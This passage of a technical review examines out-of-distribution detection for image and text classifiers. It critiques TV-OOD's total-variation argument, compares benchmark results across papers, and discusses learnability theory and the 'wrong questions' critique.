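TV-OOD uses the same formula in training and at inference, but with different labels. For an outlier, training evaluates Sc at label K+1, while the detector evaluates it at the predicted ID class.

An identity links the two. Because Sc subtracts the average of T over shuffled labels, its own average over those labels is always zero. Rearranging gives

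Σ_j m_j Sc(x,j) = −[(1 − m)/m] Sc(x,K+1)

With m = 0.5, raising an outlier's score at K+1 lowers its average score over the ID classes by the same amount. Ma and colleagues use this to argue that maximising the objective produces a good detection score.

The argument has a gap, because the identity concerns an average over all the classes, but the detector uses only the class that the outlier most resembles. Suppose the network gives an outlier ½ at both K+1 and the predicted class, and −½ at the other 99 classes. The outlier's training score is 0.495, almost the ideal 0.5, but its inference score is also 0.495, far above the ideal −0.5. The mistake reduces this outlier's contribution to the objective by only 0.005, because a shuffled label matches any given class only 0.5% of the time. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct the error that most affects the detector.

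Scoring every image by −Sc(x,K+1), which doesn't depend on the predicted class, would be more consistent. But it would discard the evidence that an image clearly belongs to one class, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found this evidence useful when test outliers differed from training outliers. Ma and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two scores.

### Whether total variation is more sensitive than KL divergence

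Ma and colleagues give two reasons for preferring total variation. The first is that it suits training in small batches. The Donsker–Varadhan formula contains the logarithm of an average, which small batches underestimate. If exp f averages 1 in one batch and 9 in another, the logarithms average 1.10, but the logarithm of the overall average is 1.61. The total variation formula contains only plain averages, so it does not have this bias.

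The second reason is Pinsker's inequality, which with KL divergence in nats is

TV² ≤ KL/2

They take this to mean that total variation is the more sensitive measure, but the inequality implies the opposite. A small KL divergence forces total variation to be small, so KL divergence can't miss a difference that total variation detects. Total variation can be arbitrarily small even when KL divergence is infinite, as Sason (2015) notes in *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*.

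For example, suppose digits make up 1% of the pictures from one source and one in a million from another, and the rest are identical garments. The total variation is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. If the second source never produces digits, the total variation is still 0.01 but the KL divergence is infinite. Ghazi and Issa, whom Ma and colleagues cite for the claim about sensitivity, use Pinsker's inequality in the usual direction, as a lower bound on KL divergence.

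Total variation can be larger than the KL divergence when two distributions are close. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart, the total variation is 0.04 and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. But the size of a divergence doesn't affect how well a score ranks images.

Ma and colleagues also use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out that this bound is never vacuous. Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous once the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, because total variation is at most 1. Ma and colleagues infer that maximising the estimate of total variation also maximises the estimate of mutual information to some extent. The inequality implies that a total variation close to 1 requires a large KL divergence. However, the training data fix both quantities, and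 the network only searches for a function T that estimates one of them. The best function for total variation discards the size of the density ratio, which an estimate of mutual information needs.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The theory gives no clear reason to expect total variation to improve detection, so the case for it depends on experiments. For CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding pictures that overlap with the CIFAR datasets. For ImageNet, they used OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. They also generated outliers by cutting an image into 64 equal blocks and rearranging them, which keeps its colours and fine textures but leaves no recognisable object.

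The table gives FPR95 averaged over the test sets. ViM is a post-hoc score that combines a classifier's features and logits, and balanced energy training is a version of energy fine-tuning that corrects for label imbalance. The version of TV-OOD without an auxiliary dataset presumably trains on the rearranged images alone, since its objective requires some outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ViT-B-16 | ImageNet, ViT-B-16 |
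|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without an auxiliary dataset* | | | | |
| Largest probability | 78.6% | 80.6% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Energy | 74.4% | 74.1% | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.2% | 57.0% | 20.5% | 37.5% |
| ViM | 28.7% | 51.5% | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| TV-OOD | 46.0% | 41.6% | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| *With an auxiliary dataset* | | | | |
| Outlier Exposure | 64.9% | 57.6% | 14.6% | 23.0% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 59.9% | 49.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |
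| Balanced energy training | 47.6% | 39.1% | 19.7% | 25.3% |
| TV-OOD | 24.9% | 27.4% | 10.5% | 22.3% |

With an auxiliary dataset, TV-OOD had the lowest FPR95 on all four networks. Its lead on ImageNet was under one percentage point, and Outlier Exposure had a higher AUROC there (0.950 against 0.948).

The results without an auxiliary dataset do not support Ma and colleagues' statement that TV-OOD consistently matches or outperforms existing methods. On DenseNet, TV-OOD did much worse than ViM and Mahalanobis distance, neither of which needs outliers, but on WideResNet it was about ten points better than ViM.

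The comparison with an auxiliary dataset also gives TV-OOD an advantage, because only TV-OOD trained on the rearranged images as well. Ma and colleagues checked this on DenseNet by using the same generated outliers in balanced energy training. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC. AugMix and CutMix alter or combine images and were applied here before the rearrangement, while OpenGAN generates artificial outliers.

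| Training outliers | Balanced energy training | TV-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures only | 47.6%, 0.914 | 44.5%, 0.910 |
| Web pictures and rearranged images | 32.5%, 0.932 | 24.9%, 0.939 |
| The same, with AugMix | 31.5%, 0.929 | 27.2%, 0.936 |
| The same, with CutMix | 37.5%, 0.913 | 33.0%, 0.923 |
| Web pictures and OpenGAN images | 30.8%, 0.929 | 25.8%, 0.948 |

Adding the rearranged images reduced the FPR95 of balanced energy training by 15 points, about two thirds of the original 23-point gap between the methods. With web pictures alone, TV-OOD led by only three points in FPR95 and had a slightly lower AUROC. The other networks were not checked this way, so their results may also overstate the benefit of the loss.

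All the CIFAR-100 test sets contain far outliers, such as textures, house numbers and scenes. The experiments therefore don't show whether TV-OOD helps with near outliers such as CIFAR-10 photographs, on which Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning both did badly.

### Total variation against other divergences

Ma and colleagues also tried other divergences in place of total variation. The table gives FPR95 for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and for ViT-B-16 on ImageNet. The total variation results are identical to those without an auxiliary dataset, so this comparison probably used only the generated outliers.

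| Objective | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 41.6% | 30.0% |
| Reverse KL divergence | 51.8% | 37.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 52.2% | 40.5% |
| GAN discriminator | 52.4% | 36.3% |
| KL divergence, Donsker–Varadhan | 52.9% | 41.8% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 53.0% | 38.1% |
| KL divergence, Nguyen's formula | 55.2% | 44.7% |
| Binary classifier | 57.6% | 45.6% |
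| Pearson χ² divergence | 92.3% | 82.1% |

This is the best evidence for total variation itself, because its lead is clear on both networks. Small-batch bias can't explain the lead, because Nguyen's formula for KL divergence also contains only plain averages, yet it did worse than the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

The shape of the best function doesn't explain the lead either. The best functions for the other divergences in the table preserve the full order of the density ratios, so in theory they should rank images at least as well. A more plausible explanation is that bounded outputs make training more stable. With 100 equal classes and m = 0.5, the density ratio for a correct image–label pair can reach 200. At that ratio, the best function for the Pearson divergence equals 398, compared with ½ for total variation. The Pearson divergence also had by far the worst results. But the experiments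 don't isolate this effect, and Ma and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work.

The 16-point gap between total variation and the binary classifier on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret because the binary classifier learns only to separate ID images from outliers, while TV-OOD also learns from the 100 class labels. A classifier trained by cross-entropy on all K+1 labels, the background-class method, would be a fairer control.

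In theory, a binary classifier's logits have the probabilistic interpretation that Ma and colleagues say they lack, because the optimal logit is the log density ratio plus a constant. Binary classifiers are also connected to information theory, which Ma and colleagues present as what sets their own outputs apart. Nowozin and colleagues show that a GAN discriminator, a binary classifier trained by cross-entropy, estimates a divergence closely related to Jensen–Shannon.

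### Earlier detectors based on total variation

Ma and colleagues describe TV-OOD as the first method to use total variation for OOD detection in image classification, but at least two earlier detectors used it in other ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) scores an input by its overlap with a few ID samples, where overlap is 1 − TV. The overlap between a single point and a continuous distribution is always zero, so the method uses an upper bound. This bound depends on the input's distance from the average of the samples and on how common vectors of its length are among them. The method needs no outliers and very little computation, but it ranks inputs by the bound rather than by total variation itself.

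Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use total variation in the loss but still score inputs by the largest softmax probability. Their method, OECC, follows Outlier Exposure but compares the prediction with the uniform distribution using total variation instead of KL divergence. They argue that this pulls all the class probabilities towards 1/K equally. A second loss term keeps the average confidence on ID images close to the training accuracy.

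On CIFAR-100, OECC lowered the false positive rate from 38.5% with Outlier Exposure to 28.9%. These figures use the other convention, the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The total variation term alone gave a rate of 26.8%, so the confidence term does not explain the improvement. Longer training might explain it. Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned with OECC for 30 passes over the data, while their Outlier Exposure averages match those Hendrycks and colleagues obtained with ten.

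The improvement came with lower classification accuracy, which fell from 75.7% to 71.3% with the total variation term alone and recovered only to 73.1% when the confidence term was added.

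## The criteria compared with one another and with confidence scores

The table applies the three questions about consistency to the methods covered so far.

| Method | Quantity scored | In the training loss? | Computed alike in both phases? | Outliers or other test inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Largest probability, entropy or energy | Only the correct label's surprisal | No, the label is unknown at inference | None |
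| ODIN | Largest probability at a high temperature | Not at that temperature | No | Outliers for tuning |
| IsoMax | Entropy of distance-based probabilities | Indirectly | No, the scale disappears | None |
| Outlier Exposure | Largest probability | Nearly | Yes | Training outliers |
| Energy fine-tuning | Energy | Yes | Yes | Training outliers |
| Activation shaping | Energy of reshaped features | No | No | Outliers for tuning |
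| Domain filter | Distance in another network's features | No | No | Outliers for some settings |
| Variational information bottleneck | Rate | Yes | Yes | None |
| Distance Aware Bottleneck | Expected distance to the centroids | Yes | Yes | None |
| Density model | Code length | Yes | Yes, except with batch normalisation | None |
| Typicality test | Gap between average code length and entropy | Partly | No | Usually a test batch |
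| Permutation test | Change in likelihood with batch composition | Partly | No, by design | A test batch |
| pNML | Regret | No | No, only the last layer changes | None |
| Ensemble | Mutual information | No | Training never computes it | None |
| Donsker–Varadhan detector | Estimated log density ratio | Yes | Yes | The whole test set |
| TV-OOD | Fit to a label, relative to a random label | Yes | Same formula, different label for outliers | Training outliers |

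Consistency alone does not predict good detection. The methods with a "yes" in both middle columns include several that work well, but they also include plain code length, which ranked digits as more ordinary than garments.

Consistency is a better guide for choosing a score for an existing network. With Outlier Exposure and both bottleneck methods, the quantity in the loss detected outliers better than the same network's usual confidence score. IsoMax is an exception, because its entropy works better when the training scale is removed at inference. ODIN and the permutation test also benefit from a mismatch between training and inference.

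Every method that needs neither outliers nor other test inputs relies on an assumption about what outliers are like. The rate works if the outliers' encodings lie far from the reference distribution, the regret works if the training set covers their features poorly, and mutual information works if the ensemble members happen to disagree about them. A method that is given outliers relies instead on the assumption that future outliers will resemble those.

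### Why figures from separate papers cannot be ranked

Ranking the methods by their published FPR95 would be meaningless. For example, the energy score on a ViT-B-16 ImageNet classifier has an average FPR95 of 74.0% in Mondal and colleagues' experiments and 32.3% in Ma and colleagues'. The two groups used different outlier sets and probably different network weights.

The choice of outliers can also reverse the ranking of two scores on a single network. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, energy did better than the largest probability over all 51 outlier sets but worse on the four established ones. Access to data matters too, since their own detector did much better when they fitted it to each test set than when fitted beforehand. Researchers who tune on outliers similar to the test outliers also have an advantage.

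Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. They used eight outlier sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (digits and garments) and synthetic. The outlier category accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between training recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. A detector's AUROC on one network is therefore a poor guide to its AUROC on another, even when both have the same architecture and training images.

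### Comparisons under shared conditions

Krumpl and colleagues found that average detection AUROC rose with classifier accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Among more accurate networks, AUROC declined slightly, with a rank correlation of −0.08. They attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as training on blended images, which narrows the range of the largest logits and increases the overlap between ID and OOD inputs.

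SCALE, which reshapes features before computing the energy, had the best mean rank, at 5.15 out of 21. The Gram method had a mean rank of 6.54, and the largest probability ranked below both. SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best on the standard network, which suggests that their designers had fitted them to its activations. The Gram method was more stable, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7% lower on the other networks than on the standard one.

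Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including several forms of entropy, while varying the network, the training data and the training method. They trained VGG-13 from scratch in three ways and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They ran each combination of network and training method five times. They sorted the outlier sets into near, mid and far groups by distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

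On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were the most consistently successful scores on near outliers. As the outliers became more distant, scores based on feature geometry did best, including CTM, which uses cosine similarity, and fDBD, which uses distance to the decision boundaries. On the transformer, no family of scores was clearly best on near outliers. On mid and far outliers, most of the best scores measured how poorly an input's features can be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features.

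Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from the geometry of its training features, without using any outliers. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network. The table shows how far the best shortlisted score fell short, in AUGRC, of the best of all 22.

| Choice of scores | Near | Mid | Far |
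|---|---|---|---|
| CTM for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The researchers report a reduction of 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM. More than half of that reduction comes simply from having eight scores to choose from, as the random shortlists show. A developer would still need a way to choose from the shortlist. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones.

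Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş compared four losses on ResNet-18, with five runs each, in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (March 2026). Prototype loss pulls inputs towards a learned point for their class. Triplet loss makes each input closer to a member of its own class than to a member of another. Average-precision loss trains the network to rank the members of each class above all other inputs. The table gives AUROC for OpenOOD's near and far outliers.

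| Loss and score | CIFAR-10: near, far | CIFAR-100: near, far | ImageNet-200: near, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax entropy | 0.882, 0.910 | 0.809, 0.805 | 0.835, 0.912 |
| Prototype, entropy or largest probability | 0.879, 0.913 | 0.800, 0.799 | 0.808, 0.897 |
| Triplet, distance to nearest training input | 0.889, 0.923 | 0.770, 0.805 | 0.744, 0.847 |
| Average precision, softmax entropy | 0.888, 0.923 | 0.793, 0.777 | 0.825, 0.905 |

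Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC overall. It was last on CIFAR-10's far outliers, but by just over one point, and it led clearly on ImageNet-200. Triplet loss did best on CIFAR-10's near outliers and worst on ImageNet-200, where its classification accuracy was 68%, compared with 87% for cross-entropy.

The triplet detector's score is a distance much like the ones in its loss, while the cross-entropy detector's score is an entropy that does not appear in its loss. The cross-entropy detector is therefore less consistent between training and inference, yet it performed better on the dataset with the most classes. This is only weak evidence against the value of consistency, because Genç and colleagues changed the loss and the score together, and the triplet networks had also learned poor features for classification.

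None of these studies includes the rate, an ensemble's mutual information, the Donsker–Varadhan detector or TV-OOD. The evidence on those criteria comes from narrower experiments, many of them run by the methods' inventors.

### Where confidence scores hold their own

Confidence scores work best for finding the classifier's own mistakes. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's analysis, the largest probability and GEN, a generalised form of entropy, performed best at this task on both networks.

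The same strength is a weakness when the goal is to find outliers, because a misclassified garment often has an uncertain prediction too. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and incorrectly:

| Score | Correctly classified against OOD | Misclassified against OOD | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
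| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| Gram method | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

On correctly classified images, the largest probability is slightly better than the other two. The AUROC over all ID images is the average of the first two columns, weighted by how many images the network gets right and wrong. At 76% accuracy, it is about 0.85 for the largest probability and 0.88 for nearest-neighbour distance. If the table's figures stayed the same, the largest probability would overtake nearest-neighbour distance above about 91% accuracy. Confidence scores should therefore look better on easy classification tasks, or in studies like Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's, which compare outliers only with correctly classified ID images.

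Confidence scores also fail badly less often. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues tested 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and training data. The AUROC of the largest logit stayed between 0.772 and 0.852. Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.636 to 0.879, and nearest-neighbour distance fell to 0.448, below chance, on an ImageNet transformer. Rescaling the features to length 1 fixed much of this problem for Mahalanobis distance, raising its average AUROC from 0.745 to 0.836, above the largest logit's 0.810.

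A developer who knows little about what outliers to expect can reasonably start with energy or the largest logit, especially for a convolutional network and near outliers. Confidence scores are a poor choice when outliers may come from a completely different domain. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the domain filter, found that a distance score on the same features worked much better in that case.

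### When OOD detection can be learned

No detector trained only on ID inputs can succeed against every possible outlier distribution, so theorists study which restrictions on the outliers make success possible. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. The learner knows the collection but receives samples only from the ID distribution in one pair.

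Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets within any chosen margin ε of the lowest possible error, with any chosen probability below 1, for every pair in the collection. It is uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for all pairs, and non-uniformly learnable if the required size may depend on the pair. The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs can occur.

| Assumption about the two distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
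|---|---|---|
| Their supports do not overlap | No | No |
| Their supports are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and one of the densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a bounded size |

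The first row holds even though a perfect detector exists whenever the supports do not overlap, because a finite sample cannot identify that detector. Outliers could lie in a gap between two training garments, however close together the garments are. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this makes even non-uniform learning impossible, which disproves a conjecture from earlier theoretical work.

The algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier under any pair that fits the training sample. When the supports are more than τ apart, the algorithm is a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ, which accepts every input within τ of some training input. For example, suppose a picture's only feature is its brightness, between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.1. With training pictures at 0.30 and 0.45, the detector accepts everything from 0.20 to 0.55.

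This example also shows why a bounded size helps. Ten intervals of width 0.1 cover the whole range, and the detector accepts all of any interval that contains at least one training picture. With 400 training pictures, the expected share of ID pictures in intervals without a training picture is below 1%, whatever the ID distribution. But with several features, the intervals become multidimensional cells, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. For the 784 pixels of a garment image, there are far too many cells for the guarantee to have much practical value.

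Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Uniform learning is impossible if the pairs in the collection can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs between ID and OOD in every possible way, and the collection does not restrict how probability is spread within each support. Ruling out such sets does not guarantee that uniform learning is possible, because Garov and Chaudhuri give an unlearnable collection whose pairs cannot divide any two inputs in every way.

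These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between the supports. However, this gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance.

### The "wrong questions" critique

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's feature space often has no such gap. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

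To estimate how much error any detector could avoid, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images and called it an oracle. Its remaining error was over 5% for near outliers with the largest version of DINOv2, despite that model's very large training set. They treated this error as irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear detector could separate features that a linear one cannot.

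A second source of error is that detectors can't identify which features are relevant. When Li and colleagues used outliers to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which outliers to expect can't reliably choose the right features.

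Confidence scores also have these problems because they are computed from the features. In addition, they do not distinguish uncertainty about the class from unfamiliarity with the input. Across 14 ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 of the largest probability, largest logit, energy and entropy was over 60%. All four scores were close to chance on pictures of striped textures.

Adding a class for outliers is a more direct way to detect them, but Li and colleagues found that it works only for outliers like those in training. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The network could detect bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

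The critique also applies to density models, and one of its examples shows that consistency between training and inference can make detection worse. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, outliers follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A normal model with mean 0 describes the ID data perfectly and minimises the training loss. Scoring inputs by their code length under this model gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes the model fit the data increasingly badly, but AUROC rises towards 0.921, the best possible value. The perfect model does worse because it flags very low values as well as high ones, and the outliers are mostly high.

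If the outliers were equally likely to be on either side, the perfect model's score would be the best possible, so the example does not show that density is always the wrong choice.

### Replies to the critique

Published replies have been few and mostly indirect. The critics say that a detector should estimate the likelihood ratio, meaning the OOD density divided by the ID density. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already argued that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a fix for density scores. The two papers therefore largely agree on what a detector should estimate. How well it can approximate that ratio without seeing the outliers remains in dispute.

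*CORE* partly answers the critique, because it improves detection using only ID data. *CORE* found that the component of the features that does not affect the predicted class's logit points in a characteristic direction for each class. The detector measures how closely an input matches that direction and adds the result to the energy. This gave an average AUROC of 0.849, the highest in the paper's comparison. Li and colleagues had found that combining features and logits did not consistently help, but they tested other combinations. The new result weakens the claim that such combinations are futile, but it does not refute the critique, because the error is still large.

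In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to the critique and describes the two papers as complementary. The study began with a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The score was low because the benchmark mistakenly treated memos as outliers, even though the network had trained on memos and the ID examples used to fit the detector included them. After Balachandran removed memos from both the training data and those ID examples and retrained the network, the AUROC for memos rose to 0.911.

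Some apparent failures of OOD detection may therefore be caused by flaws in the benchmark. A warning sign is that a classifier with access to the labels separates the two groups almost perfectly while every detector without labels does badly. In a test, this sign appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated benchmarks and one of 32 clean ones. When Balachandran applied the check to 24 standard pairings of training data and outliers, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and he attributes that flag to the difficulty of the pair. Errors of this kind therefore do not explain the poor results on standard benchmarks.

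The corrected experiments mostly support the critics. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier trained with labels reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The features contained the necessary information, but the detectors did not identify which directions to use.

### Text and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but Balachandran also tested text and found the same gap. When posts about Macintosh hardware were the outliers for a newsgroup classifier, the detectors reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.60, while the classifier trained with labels reached 0.88.

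Li and colleagues tested confidence scores on a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. FPR95 was above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on the other outlier set. An uninformative score would have an FPR95 of 95%. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so it is a covariate shift that the model might handle correctly, and failing to flag its inputs is not necessarily harmful.

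Models that generate text pose a new problem because they have no fixed set of classes. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tests scores on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The outliers are Reddit posts, chat conversations and articles from two other news collections. Two of the scores, entropy and perplexity, are computed from the model's predictions for the summary it generates. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. The other scores in the table use distances between internal features.

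| Score | AUROC, CNN and Daily Mail articles | AUROC, average of four sets | FPR95, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417 | 0.638 | 63.2% |
| Entropy | 0.598 | 0.793 | 56.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, summary features | 0.627 | 0.860 | 41.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, summary features | 0.742 | 0.885 | 39.0% |
| AP-OOD, summary features | 0.935 | 0.964 | 16.3% |
| AP-OOD, article features | 0.975 | 0.989 | 4.7% |

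As with images, a likelihood score can rank outliers as more ordinary than ID inputs, and perplexity does so for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Also as with images, distances between features can detect outliers much better than confidence scores can when the outliers are far from the training data.

However, the likelihood failure may have a different cause. Perplexity measures the surprisal of the generated summary, not of the article. Hofmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Such a stock phrase can have very low perplexity even though the summary is useless. There is also a mismatch between training and inference, because training minimises the surprisal of summaries written by people, whereas the detector measures the surprisal of the model's own output.

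AP-OOD, by contrast, is fully consistent between training and inference, because its loss is the average of its anomaly score over the training texts. Its basic version needs no outliers. It also avoids averaging a text's token features into a single vector. Suppose an ID text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an outlier has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them. AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Its gain was far smaller on English–French translation, where it reduced FPR95 from 77.1% to 70.4%.

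For models that process both images and text, even the definition of an outlier is uncertain. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models learn from such broad data that nobody can list the classes they have or haven't seen. It instead calls an object OOD if it has little to do with the main content of the image, or if it appears in an unusual form. An ordinary cup in the background of a street scene could count as OOD.

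They select such objects using pointwise mutual information, the term that one image–caption pair contributes to the mutual information between images and captions:

PMI(x,c) = log [p(x,c) / (p(x)p(c))]

Models like CLIP learn to match images with captions through a contrastive loss. The best possible matching score under that loss equals the PMI plus a constant that depends on the image. The score is therefore a sound way to rank captions for the same image, but it is less suitable for comparing different images against one threshold, as a detector must, because the constant can vary between images.

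Lin and colleagues found that ten vision-language models answered questions about these objects less accurately than questions about ordinary ones. The benchmark measures how accurately the models answer, not how well they can flag unfamiliar inputs, so it does not test whether detectors rank the same way on these models as on image classifiers.
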